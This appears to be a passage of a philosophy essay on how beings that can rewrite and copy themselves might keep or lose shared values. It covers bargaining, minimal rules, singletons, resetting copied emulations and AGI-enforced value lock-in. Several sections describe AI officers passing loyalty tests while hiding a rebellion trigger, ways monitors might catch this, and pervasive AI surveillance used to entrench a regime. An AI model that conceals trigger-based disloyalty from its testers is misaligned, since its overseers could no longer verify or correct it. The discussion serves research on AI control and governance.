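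This would help the settlers because a public commitment stays the same when the person who made it changes their preferences. If Ada promises Ben ten logs in exchange for a concert, then rewrites herself overnight so that she no longer cares about concerts, she still owes him the logs. Singh let agents cancel commitments, but only when further rules allowed it. The settlers would need such rules too, because otherwise anyone could escape a commitment by removing their own desire to keep it.

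Public commitments let Ben see what Ada has promised and, later, whether she has kept her promise. To predict whether she will keep it, he would also need to know something about her preferences, or about what would happen to her if she broke it.

### Dividing the galaxies

Common rules let beings trade as well as keep the peace. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a rich man who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because he wants them much more than their owners do. Trade can serve moral aims in the same way. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, they can agree that Bob will recycle and Annie will stop littering, and both will think the world has improved.

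Their most ambitious example involves two groups that divide the universe. The larger group has fairly ordinary values and would be almost completely satisfied if the Milky Way became a pleasant place to live. The smaller group is made up of utilitarians, who care about every galaxy. The first group takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets a future it considers nearly perfect, although neither has persuaded the other.

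How much the groups gain from bargaining depends on what they want. Suppose they have 1,000 galaxies and each group could use half of every galaxy, which would give it half of what it wants. The table compares this split with the best bargain in three cases.

| What the two groups want | Half of every galaxy each | Best bargain |
|---|---|---|
| One gets 95% of what it wants from the Milky Way; the other values all galaxies equally | 50% and 50% | 95% and 99.9% |
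| One wants blissful minds and the other wants wise minds; a mind that is both costs 1.2 times as much | 50% and 50% | 83% and 83% |
| Each wants as many temples as possible to its own god | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

In the second case, the groups gain by making something they both value, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good. In the third, no temple can serve both gods, and every galaxy one group gains is lost to the other. They can still agree to divide the galaxies and avoid a war, but neither gets more than it could by using its own share.

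Groups can also gain from trade if they differ in how soon they want things or how much risk they will accept. A group that wants to help people alive today might trade a distant galaxy for resources it can use now.

Bargains become much harder when both groups always want more and don't care where or when they get it. They may be impossible when one group's gain is the other's loss, as with the two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht. The same is true if Ada can't bear torture anywhere and Ben wants torture for its own sake. Ada might pay him to give it up, but this could encourage others to threaten torture to get paid.

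Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that groups with similar values may have less to gain from trade than groups that care about different things. A worshipper and an environmentalist can usually bargain more easily than two worshippers of rival gods. The settlers all started out caring about the same forest. If half of them come to want it wild and half want it made into a garden, they may find it harder to trade with each other than with people who only want concert halls.

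The timing of a bargain matters too. Someone who still lacks ordinary comforts may give up distant galaxies for little in return. Once they have every comfort, their remaining wants may be ones that more galaxies would always help satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill think great wealth and long reflection could each make such wants more common. The settlers might therefore do best to divide resources early, though a settler whose wants later grew would have reason to regret the deal.

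Some ways of making decisions would also prevent good bargains. A majority could ban something it mildly dislikes, even if a minority treasures it and would gladly pay for permission. And if a few beings hold all the power, people with other values may have nothing to offer them.

### What the rules would contain

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that any lasting society needs rules against violence, some form of property, and a way to make promises binding. He based this on plain facts about people, including that they are easy to hurt, roughly equal in strength, and only moderately generous. He also noted that these facts could have been different, and that people with shells nobody could pierce would have less need for rules against violence.

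Beings that can rewrite and copy themselves would need a somewhat different list. A reasonable minimum for the settlement might be:

- Nobody may attack another settler or alter another settler's mind without consent.
- Everyone may keep what they own, and give or trade it away.
- People must keep their contracts, and changing one's preferences doesn't cancel a debt.
- Anyone may leave an association.
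- An agreed judge settles disputes, using agreed standards of evidence.
- The settlers can change the rules only by an agreed procedure.

Rawls stresses the standards of evidence because he thinks an agreement about justice is worthless if people have no common way to decide whether somebody has kept to it. His list is longer than this one, and includes equal political rights, fair opportunities, and enough material means for everyone to use their freedoms. In his later work, Nozick wanted a shorter list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought a society should force people to follow only the "ethics of respect", a set of rights not to be harmed or interfered with. People could adopt further layers of ethics if they wished.

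A shorter list of rules is easier for beings with different values to accept, but it protects them less. If Ben loses everything he owns through bad luck, the minimum rules allow his neighbours to let him starve.

Even a short list may contain conflicts. Alessandro Ferrara's *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* contrasts Rawls with the philosopher John Gray, who favours a modus vivendi. Both think some goods are necessary for any worthwhile life, but Gray thinks these goods, including rights, often conflict. In the settlement, a judge might have to inspect Ada's mind to resolve a dispute, though she has a right to keep it private. The judge would then have to decide whether privacy or a fair hearing matters more, and the settlers' different values would lead them to different answers.

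### Who the rules are for

Before the settlers can follow common rules, they have to know whom the rules cover. They can't decide this by a vote unless they already know who may vote. Hanson's argument suggests including those who can obey the law and have something to trade. He says people don't really like wild animals much, because animals don't keep the peace and are hard to deal with. One of his commenters objected that Americans have increasingly protected wild creatures for over a century. By this test, the animals in the old forest would not be parties to the rules, even if many settlers think "nobody should suffer" includes them. The animals would have to rely on settlers who cared enough to protect them or to pay others to do so.

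Copying raises the question again for beings that clearly count. Suppose that each of the 1,000 settlers has one vote and Ada makes 999 copies of herself. If every copy has a vote, there are now 1,000 Adas and 999 other settlers, so she controls the settlement without breaking a rule. If all the Adas share her original vote, she gains nothing by copying herself. But after a century of separate lives and rewrites, the Adas may have no more in common than any other thousand people, and they would still share one vote.

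Debts and crimes cause similar trouble. If Ada owed Ben 100 before she made her first copy, each Ada might owe him 100, each might owe 50, or only the original might owe anything. Under the last rule, the original could give all her money to the copy and leave Ben with nothing. Sunstein observes that people who agree that murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. The settlers could likewise agree that murder is wrong but disagree about whether deleting one of two identical copies is murder. Settlers who copy themselves often will probably prefer different answers from those who never do.

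Common rules have the most trouble protecting beings that a settler creates. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that groups of people have often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds wouldn't do it either if their makers had designed them never to complain and to enjoy their servitude, even though the servitude might still be bad for them.

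The minimum rules do little for such minds. Ben may not alter another settler's mind without consent, but when he creates a mind, there is nobody yet to ask. The new being is free to leave, but he has designed it never to want to, and to agree to any contract he offers. The settlers could add a rule about what kinds of minds anyone may create. But they would have to decide which lives are bad for the beings who live them, and by then their values may be too different for them to agree.

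## The view that uniformity can be imposed

The settlers may disagree too much to protect the minds that Ben creates, but a strong enough ruler wouldn't need them to agree. It could forbid Ben to create such minds, or rewrite him so that he no longer wanted to. Several writers have argued that a single power could control a population like this for a very long time. They see such control as a danger as well as a possible solution.

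### What a singleton could do

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton must be able to prevent internal and external threats and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't count if independent space colonies were within reach.

A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine too powerful for anyone to resist. Bostrom also includes cases where nobody is in charge. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same values, as Smith once expected of rational beings, they would form a singleton. A population whose moral code required its followers to favour one another might also form one. Once enough people followed the code and could spot those who didn't, everyone else would gain by adopting it.

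In his 2004 paper, Bostrom explained why a singleton might be necessary. He worried that beings which gave up music, love, play and perhaps even consciousness might work more efficiently and outcompete everyone else. It would be hard to stop such beings from appearing, because learning and enhancement would keep producing new kinds of mind, and some people alive today would probably give up these things for greater efficiency if they could.

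Alternatively, a government could tax the efficient workers and subsidise everyone else. A single country that did this would fall behind countries that didn't, and it might foresee this and drop the policy early. A singleton has no rivals, so it could keep the tax forever. Bostrom claims that if competition turns out this badly, only global coordination can control which kinds of being survive, though he doesn't claim to know that it will.

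### Uniform values or a few limits

Suppose a council gains complete control of the settlement. It could rewrite the preferences of all 1,000 settlers so that they cared about suffering and the forest in exactly the same proportions as the founders did, and rewrite them again whenever they changed. Or it could let the settlers want whatever they liked, but forbid them to clear the forest or make anyone suffer.

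Bostrom mostly suggests limits, such as taxes and a ban on creating the most dangerous kinds of being. He expects many beings with unappealing values to be harmless or even useful, and he thinks a singleton could let people experiment because it could step in if an experiment went wrong.

Limits usually require much less control than uniformity. The council only has to watch the forest to protect it, but to keep everyone's values the same, it would have to examine every preference of every settler and measure how strong each one was. Suffering is harder to police, because Ben can suffer without doing anything his neighbours would notice.

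With the right limits, the forest could stand forever even if hardly any settlers cared about it. But the council and its officers would have to keep wanting to enforce those limits, so the settlement would still need lasting values, though only among them.

The settlers could create the council by agreement, so it needn't seize power. On the day of the founding, the 1,000 settlers all rank possible futures in the same order, and if they expect their values to drift, they have a reason to create the council while they still agree. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that even rivals could do something similar by agreeing on a compromise, designing AI systems whose goal is to uphold it, and giving those systems enough military power to enforce it.

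### Copying one trusted mind

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how a government could keep a large staff loyal by using emulations, another name for uploads. It could save an emulation as a file, then question copies of it, put them through staged situations and examine their software until it was confident of their loyalties. Every new copy of that file would start with the same loyalties. The government could make billions of copies to staff its army, police and civil service, with as many as one officer for every other resident.

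The officers' values might drift once they started work, so the government would delete each officer after a short time and start a fresh copy from the file. Suppose each officer's values take one random step a day, as in the random walk described earlier. After a century, the variance of each number would be 36,500s². If a fresh copy took over every 30 days, the variance would never exceed 30s². The officers would typically stay about 35 times closer to the original values than they would be after a century without replacement, and the distance wouldn't keep growing.

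Most people would object to being deleted after 30 days. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members would accept this. Some might accept it because they think a person survives as long as a very similar mind does. For them, being replaced by a copy made the night before would be no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Others might accept it for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

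Copying a mind doesn't guarantee shared values, since each copy of Ada might want wealth only for itself. Finnveden and colleagues give this as one reason copies of a human might come into conflict. Shulman partly answers this by arguing that if Ada cares equally about two future copies of herself, she will usually get more of what she wants if they also care equally about each other. So she has a reason to change them before they start work.

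Copied officers could also help rivals build a singleton by agreement. Shulman imagines two states that don't trust each other and want to ban a dangerous technology. Each contributes copies of a mind it trusts to joint inspection teams, and any member can raise the alarm. The inspectors may send only short, public messages, and the states regularly reset them to their saved versions, so they can't carry secrets home. More states could join until the inspectors covered the whole world. Shulman notes that a staff of copies could enforce a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

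### Storing values without errors

The saved files have to last too. Suppose the council keeps three copies of a record, and each has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong in any year. Once a year the council compares them, goes by the majority, and repairs any copy that differs. Assume the worst, which is that copies that go wrong always agree with one another. The majority is then wrong if two or three copies go wrong in the same year:

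3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

So the council gets a wrong answer about three times in a million, compared with 1,000 times in a million for a single copy. Each extra pair of copies makes failure roughly 300 times less likely.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority in one year | Chance of at least one in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 3 in 1 million | 95% |
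| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.0035% |

Finnveden and colleagues point out that better codes can do this with much less storage, and that the same idea works for computation. Several machines can each do the same part of a calculation and pass on the most common result. The number of machines needed for each part grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length.

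All this assumes the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a one in 100,000 chance each year that someone gets into every archive and changes all the copies in the same way. With five copies, this is about 1,000 times as likely as an accidental failure, and adding more copies to the same archives won't help. If the council orders a change, error correction will preserve the new version as reliably as it preserved the old one. Deliberate change is therefore a much bigger obstacle to lasting values than accidental error.

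### Inspecting minds and controlling the tools of change

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will make lock-in technically feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. In their view, an institution with AGI could keep pursuing almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers support the institution at the start, and they make no claim about how likely anyone is to build one.

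AI officers would remove some of the usual threats to a regime, since they don't age and don't have to want anything that conflicts with their work. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that succession was the great weakness of totalitarian states, and that any technology that helped to solve this problem would be dangerous. Officers and rulers who never died would largely solve it.

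The council would also need to check its officers. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing copies of them in simulated crises, where a disloyal officer could do the most damage. The testers should be at least as capable as the officers, so they can spot any clue that would give the test away. But an officer might plan to rebel only when it saw the factors of a certain enormous number. If the testers couldn't calculate those factors, no test would reveal the plan. The council could guard against this by supervising officers closely whenever they met something new and reading their internal computations.

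Finnveden and colleagues think the council could stay in power by controlling only a few things outside its own staff. It would have to stop anyone from building weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, from forming a rival of similar strength, and from leaving to start a rival elsewhere. If AIs greatly outnumbered people, the council could assign an AI to watch each person without using much of the economy's output.

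Keeping the settlers' values uniform would require more than this, because they can already rewrite themselves. The council could take away their tools and license every change, or rewrite the settlers once so that they never wanted to change again. Bostrom thinks preventing every unwanted kind of being might require a completely static society, with no enhancement, personal experiments or social reform. He considers such a society undesirable in itself.

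The council needn't be very stable at first. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 0.004%. But if it halved that yearly risk every century, it would have about a 13% chance of lasting forever. Finnveden and colleagues expect institutions to invest in stability gradually like this. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls a similar idea "lock-in escape velocity".

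It is uncertain how far these arguments hold. Finnveden and colleagues think a society that met no aliens could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years, but they admit they can't rule out every source of drift. Holden Karnofsky made a similar claim about billions of years, but he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, on the blog Cold Takes.

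### Keeping the enforcers the same

The council's officers can change themselves too, and even a loyal one could make a mistake or accept a series of small changes. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore reset officers often, use those that have learned less to check those that have learned more, and decide important questions by majority vote.

Voting works less well for minds than for damaged records. If 1,000 officers are copies of one mind, an argument that persuades one will probably persuade them all. The council could give the copies different experiences before they vote, which Finnveden and colleagues also suggest. This would make their mistakes more independent, but it might also make their values less alike.

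Someone also has to control the saved file. If the council's members can replace it, the officers' loyalty lasts only as long as the members' own values do. If nobody can replace it, the settlement is stuck with any mistake in the file. Requiring every council member to approve a replacement would make a bad change less likely, but it would also let one stubborn member block a good one.

### Applying old values to new conditions

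Even with a perfect record of the founders' values, the council may not know what to do. Suppose a disease begins to kill the old forest, and only trees with altered genes can survive it. The record requires the old forest to stand, but the council can't tell from it whether a forest of altered trees would still be the old one.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing minds as well as texts. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology, but the council could run saved copies of the founders and ask them about the trees. It could run many copies, tell each one the facts in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. If the order changed the answer, the council would know that the answer was partly arbitrary.

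But a founder would have to learn a lot before it could judge a very different world, and learning might change its values. The council could never correct the founders' mistakes if it rejected every conclusion that would shock an uninformed founder, and it couldn't detect drift if it accepted them all. Carlsmith faced the same problem with the imaginary version of himself who loved tiny mirrors.

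A very cautious council could refuse to hear troublesome arguments and stop philosophical research. Finnveden and colleagues think values could then survive even if they turned out to be incoherent. They also accept that reflection might lead every institution to roughly the same values, in which case only institutions that refused to reflect could keep different ones.

The council could instead appoint a central court and have every officer follow its rulings. This would keep the officers in agreement about the trees, but the founders might have disagreed with the court.

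### Decay and distance

Hanson raised another doubt in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Large computer programs tend to decay, because each new feature makes more of their parts depend on one another. Changes become harder to make, until programmers throw the program away and write another. Legal systems get tangled in much the same way, though someone occasionally simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Empires fall, and old firms grow more slowly than young ones.

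Whole industries and the living world seem to resist decay better, because new firms and species keep replacing old ones. Hanson leaves open whether a world government would be more like an industry or a single firm. He wonders whether a very simple government, with few connections between its parts, would decay less. If so, a council that enforced a few limits might outlast one that managed everybody's preferences.

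The council could remove the problems it had accumulated by resetting itself to its original state, but it would also lose whatever it had learned about a settlement that had changed in the meantime. It could avoid this by preventing the settlement from changing. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth if it was willing to give up growth and new technology.

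The council might survive even if it decayed. A badly run firm fails because its customers go elsewhere, but the settlers would have nowhere else to go. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson says a world government could preserve itself even if it was harmful, though he expects it to promise more than it can deliver.

Hanson has since worried about a government that doesn't decay. *Beware Competent World Govt* discusses futarchy, his proposal that people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He thinks a world futarchy whose goal was to last as long as possible and keep its residents happy might prevent any rival from arising while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

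Distance would make enforcement slower. If a colony 1,000 light years away rewrote its values, the news would take 1,000 years to arrive, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 10,000 years to get there. By then the colony might be stronger than the fleet.

Bostrom would deal with the problem of distance before any colonists left. They would have a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, one of which would require them to give their descendants the same desire. They would also have to check for this desire more strictly as technology improved. The singleton could postpone colonisation until it was able to make such colonists. It could also settle only a few nearby stars, so that messages took a few years. Distance is therefore a serious problem for a singleton that relies on punishment, but less serious for one that can make reliable minds.

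### Whether it would be right

A singleton might be feasible but still a terrible idea. Bostrom thinks a good one could end arms races, prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, and stop a small group with a decisive technology from taking everything. But if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. When a single country is badly governed, its people can flee or copy a better system from abroad, and other countries may intervene. Bostrom suggests a good singleton could recreate some of this protection by keeping many different societies inside it.

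The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly argues that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet", the main protection that Nozick and Kukathas offered. The settlement's council might even have to forbid people to leave, since anyone who left could build a rival.

The methods could also do harm. Finnveden and colleagues warn that some of their tests and resets would raise severe ethical problems if the minds involved were human, or could suffer as humans do. The founders wanted nobody in the settlement to suffer, so a council that terrified copies of its officers to test their loyalty would violate one of the values it was trying to protect.

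The imposed values may also be wrong. MacAskill thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather reach a state in which many moral views can flourish and many futures are still possible. Finnveden and colleagues reply, in effect, that staying open may require a strong institution, because otherwise somebody else could lock in bad values first. They suggest one that resists every change except those made through approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In the settlement, the council would then have to stop people from rewriting or copying voters to win a vote.

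### Lewis on choosing everyone's values

The novelist and scholar C. S. Lewis (1944), in *The Abolition of Man*, argued that people who set out to choose everyone's values would have no standard left to choose by. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each new power over nature is also a power that some people have over others. People who learn to drop bombs from planes can also be bombed.
2. Human nature is the last part of nature that people will learn to control. A generation that could shape its descendants as it liked would have power over everyone who came after it.
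3. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that they thought bound them too. The new planners would treat morality as something they could manufacture.
4. They would have to decide which morality to manufacture. Any value they used to decide would itself be one of the things they were deciding about, so relying on it would beg the question.
5. They would therefore end up following whichever of their impulses happened to be strongest, and so would everybody they had shaped.

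A defender of goal preservation would reject the fourth step, because the council can choose by the values it already has. If it cares about the forest, it will make settlers who care about the forest, and it doesn't need a standard outside all values to do so. Someone can also judge one value by others, as Hubin's lover of dangerous sports did when he thought about his family. The planners would have no standard left only if they gave up all their values at once.

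Lewis could answer that they already have, because once they see their own consciences as products of conditioning, they have no reason to obey them. But learning what caused a value doesn't always weaken it. Parents who read that hormones helped make them love their children don't usually stop loving them. His argument therefore seems weak against a council that still believes in the founders' values, and much stronger against one that has put every value aside to design the best possible set from scratch. That council could rewrite its own conscience too, so a passing mood might determine what everyone wanted for the next million years.

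The first two steps don't depend on how the planners choose. Even if the founders chose well, everyone born later would live under their power. Lewis accepted that such people might be perfectly happy. In the settlement, the council could make sure that people were happy and approved of whatever values it gave them, so their approval would not be evidence that it had chosen well.

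## Whether beings can see one another's preferences

A council that wants loyal officers has to find out what those officers want, and settlers who want trustworthy neighbours have to do the same. If the settlers can see one another's preferences, a being may gain by changing its own, because others will then treat it better, but if they can't, it may do better by pretending to have changed them.

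### Changing in order to be trusted

Suppose Ada cares only about the forest. She asks Ben to spend the winter repairing her firebreaks and promises to pay him in spring. Once he has done the work, paying him will only take money away from the forest, so she won't want to. Ben foresees this and refuses.

If Ada can rewrite herself while Ben watches, she can add a strong dislike of breaking her word. Ben then does the work and she pays him. The forest gets its firebreaks at a price she was willing to pay, so the change was good by her original preferences. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) made this argument about artificial agents in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, building on one of Omohundro's exceptions to goal preservation.

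They list three conditions that will usually have to hold. The being must expect the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of what it wants. The first condition can hold because Ben responds to the change itself. He won't work for Ada until her preferences change, however she plans to behave, so she can't get the same benefit by keeping her old preferences and acting as if she had the new ones.

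When everyone can do this, anyone who doesn't will look suspicious. Miller and colleagues imagine a truth-telling spell that you could cast on yourself before a first date or a criminal trial, and people would distrust you if you didn't. Reputations might also matter less, because a being that had broken its word could rewrite itself to be trustworthy again.

Complete honesty can leave a being worse off, though. Suppose Ada has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if it can't tell which kind it faces, it will only raid the fields. If Ada can't lie, she will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so her silence will reveal a weak one. If everyone knows she can lie, nobody will believe her and she will always suffer a raid. Say she values being left alone at 10, a raid at 8 and destruction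 at 0. Honesty gives her 5 on average and a known willingness to lie gives her 8, so she would want to be honest about debts but willing to lie about castles.

### Concern for everyone and concern for one's own kind

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard game for studying trust. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and here they receive the following payoffs:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
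|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | 3 each | Ada 0, Ben 5 |
| Ada defects | Ada 5, Ben 0 | 1 each |

A selfish player defects whatever the other does, so two selfish players get 1 each when they could have had 3.

Suppose the settlers meet in random pairs. A share x of them care about everyone and add their partner's payoff to their own when deciding what to do. With a cooperator, they value cooperating at 6 and defecting at 5. With a defector, they value cooperating at 5 and defecting at 2. They therefore always cooperate, and selfish settlers take advantage of them:

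- Settlers who care about everyone get 3x on average.
- Selfish settlers get 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x.

The selfish settlers do better whatever x is. If half the settlement cares about everyone, the averages are 1.5 and 3.

Now suppose everyone's preferences are visible, and the caring settlers add their partner's payoff to their own only when the partner has the same kind of concern. They cooperate with one another and defect against selfish settlers. They average 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, while selfish settlers always get 1. This conditional concern never does worse than selfishness, and it does better whenever anyone else shares it.

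In nature, a more successful preference spreads over generations. The settlers can change faster because they can rewrite their own preferences. A selfish settler who works out the payoffs can see that it would get more by adopting conditional concern, so it should make that change for selfish reasons. A selfish population whose members can see one another's preferences could therefore give up selfishness very quickly.

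Settlers who care about everyone have less reason to narrow their concern. Whenever such a settler meets a selfish one, their payoffs total 5. If she defected too, they would total only 2, which is worse by her standards. She should narrow her concern only if doing so would persuade enough selfish settlers to change.

### When some selfish beings escape detection

Suppose that in each meeting a cooperator detects a selfish partner with probability q. Cooperators follow a simple rule, which is to defect against anyone they detect and cooperate with everyone else. Assume for now that they always recognise one another. A cooperator who meets a selfish settler gets 1 if she detects him and 0 if she doesn't, for an average of q. The selfish settler gets 1 or 5, for an average of 5 − 4q. So the averages over all meetings are:

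- cooperators: 3x + q(1 − x)
- selfish settlers: (5 − 4q)x + (1 − x)

For q above one half, cooperators do at least as well once their share of the population reaches

x = (1 − q)/(3q − 1)

| Chance of detecting a selfish partner | Share of cooperators needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% |

Selfish settlers do better than cooperators when the share of cooperators is below the required level, so cooperators have a reason to become selfish, while above that level selfish settlers have a reason to become cooperators. With detection at 90%, about 60 cooperators among the 1,000 settlers would be enough to move the settlement towards cooperation. With detection at 60%, it would take 500.

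The assumption that cooperators always recognise one another matters most when they are poor at detecting selfish settlers. If each independently mistakes a fellow cooperator for a selfish settler 30% of the time, their average payoff with each other falls from 3 to 2.61. The share they need then rises from about 6% to 8% if they detect selfish settlers 90% of the time, and from 50% to 98% if they detect them 60% of the time.

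Checking may also take effort. In a settlement with no selfish members left, a cooperator who never checks gets the same 3 as everyone else without that effort. If many settlers stop checking, a selfish newcomer will do very well.

### What economists have proved

Economists have studied such questions in general using the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, preferences determine how beings behave, and their behaviour determines their material payoffs. Preferences that bring higher payoffs become more common. What a being wants can differ completely from what helps it spread.

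Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, considered large populations whose members meet at random to play a game. They called an outcome stable, roughly, if no small group of newcomers with other preferences could do better than the existing members. When players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the prisoner's dilemma means both cooperate. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only its own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both defect.

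Visibility has this effect because it lets conditional cooperators treat one another differently from defectors. If a few of them enter a population where everyone defects, they get 1 from each defector, as the defectors do, but 3 from one another, so mutual defection is unstable. If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, the newcomers have to treat everyone alike and lose this advantage.

Dekel and colleagues also studied players who see one another's preferences only some of the time. Their conclusions about outcomes in which players don't randomise mostly hold when players see preferences almost always or almost never. The one exception is that an inefficient outcome can be stable when preferences are completely hidden, but unstable if there is even a tiny chance of seeing them. *A Note on Evolution of Preferences* (2017) shows that this exception arises when a player occasionally gets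 a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences. If the signals are almost uninformative, the inefficient outcomes remain stable however often players receive them. The settlers might therefore benefit more from rare but thorough inspections than from constantly watching one another's faces.

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) found another way for selfishness to lose, even when preferences are hidden. They dropped the assumption that beings meet at random and supposed that those with the same preferences meet more often than chance would predict. Evolution then favours a being that values an action at

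(1 − k) × (its own payoff) + k × (the payoff it would get if its partner did the same)

Here k is the degree to which like meets like, from 0 if beings meet at random to 1 if they meet only their own kind. When this being meets a cooperator, it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − k) + k, or 5 − 4k, so it cooperates if k is above one half. The average payoffs give the same threshold. When k is one half, a rare defector among cooperators meets another defector half the time and averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as the cooperators. When k is higher, the defector averages less than they do.

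In the settlement, k could be high for a being that mostly dealt with its own copies. But the theorem assumes that k is fixed, and beings that can choose whom they deal with can change it. Jonathan Newton showed that Alger and Weibull's results are fragile if k can evolve. Other critics have found that ordinary altruism does as well as this preference, or better, if players can randomise.

### Choosing whom to deal with

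In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) model beings that choose their partners. A pair can agree on how to play, as long as neither would gain by breaking the agreement. An outcome is stable if no two beings would both rather leave their partners for each other.

In one example, a pair gets the largest total, 10, when one member accepts 2 and the other takes 8. Two selfish beings both hold out for the better role and end up with 3 each. A being that cares only about the total will accept 2 every time, so a more selfish partner can keep taking 8.

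Wang and Wu call a being "parochial efficient" if it cares about the pair's total payoff only when its partner is of the same kind, and gets nothing it values from dealing with anyone else. Two such beings can take turns in the better role and average 5 each. In any two-player game with a finite number of actions, parochial efficient beings do at least as well on average as any rival type, whatever each type's share of the population.

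Another kind of being wants the largest total payoff first and its own payoff second. It does as well as a parochial being when preferences are visible, but can lose its advantage when they are hidden. If it offers a stranger a fair deal, the stranger may be of another type and cheat after accepting. This risk doesn't deter a parochial being, which gets nothing it values from other types anyway. Wang and Wu show that in any stable outcome parochial beings play efficiently with one another and keep their advantage, even when nobody can see preferences directly.

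That sounds more optimistic than the detection example, in which hidden selfish settlers did real damage. The two differ mainly because Wang and Wu describe only the end result of the sorting. A parochial being could still lose a lot to impostors while it looked for its own kind.

Even if the settlers reached this outcome, they might not like it. The founders wanted nobody in the settlement to suffer, but a parochial being ignores everyone of a different type. The difference between these preferences hardly matters while all 1,000 settlers are alike. But if 300 of them rewrite even a small part of their parochial preference, the two groups may stop caring about each other. Even members of the same group don't fully share a value, because each cares about the total in its own partnership and not in everyone else's.

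### More than one stable morality

In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) found that evolution can favour several kinds of moral being, although so far it has seemed to favour only one. They started from moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, which holds that people's moral judgements rest on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

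Avataneo and colleagues turned each foundation into a rule that adds rewards to a player's material payoffs. Fairness adds a reward for the more equal outcome, and care adds one for whatever leaves the other player best off. If Ada has a fairness reward of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma above, she values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting at 5. With a defector, she values cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1 + 3 = 4, so she copies her partner. If she had a care reward of 3 instead, she would cooperate with everyone, and selfish players would take advantage of her.

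They used the same test of stability as Dekel and colleagues, with random meetings, visible preferences, and games in which each player has two actions. For almost every such game, the five foundations can produce almost every stable preference. Two foundations are enough if the pair is fairness and sanctity or care and loyalty. Every game also has at least two stable moral principles, so beings with different principles can coexist without one displacing the other.

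The mathematics is more rigorous than its link to real morality. Avataneo and colleagues define sanctity as doing what would be best if everyone did it, however much one loses by it, and authority as a preference for having more than the other player. They admit that readers may question these definitions, and that a game with two actions cannot represent obedience to a superior. They also extended the results to cases where players see one another's preferences imperfectly and, in part, to games with more actions.

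Their work suggests a further problem for settlers who can judge one another only by behaviour. In some games, care and sanctity reward the same actions, and so do fairness and loyalty. Ben could watch Ada play such a game for years without learning which principle she holds. If he guessed wrong, her behaviour might surprise him as soon as the game changed.

### Whether competition for trust would make everyone alike

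Miller and colleagues suggest that artificial agents might still converge on nearly the same utility function if competition were harsh enough. They give four conditions: many agents compete for resources they need to survive, any agent that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies, all the agents have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition.

Suppose each agent devotes a fraction p of its utility function to influencing others, for example by being a loyal ally, and the rest to its original goals. Other things being equal, someone choosing an ally will prefer an agent that gives its allies 51% of the weight in its utility function over one that gives them 50%. So each agent gains by having a slightly higher p than its rivals, and p rises towards 1. If one utility function is best for winning resources in this way, every agent without it will die.

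The second condition matters a lot. Suppose a settler gets 10p units of food and needs 6 to live. If there is enough food for everyone, it can stop at p = 0.6 and keep 40% of its original concerns. It has to give up more only if settlers with a higher p can take its food.

The settlers might also agree to cap p. The visibility that makes these changes worthwhile would help them enforce the cap, though a settler could cheat by showing its change to only one neighbour. Miller and colleagues point out that if sharing a utility function helped the agents cooperate, they might start to limit competition. The fourth condition would then fail, and convergence would become less likely.

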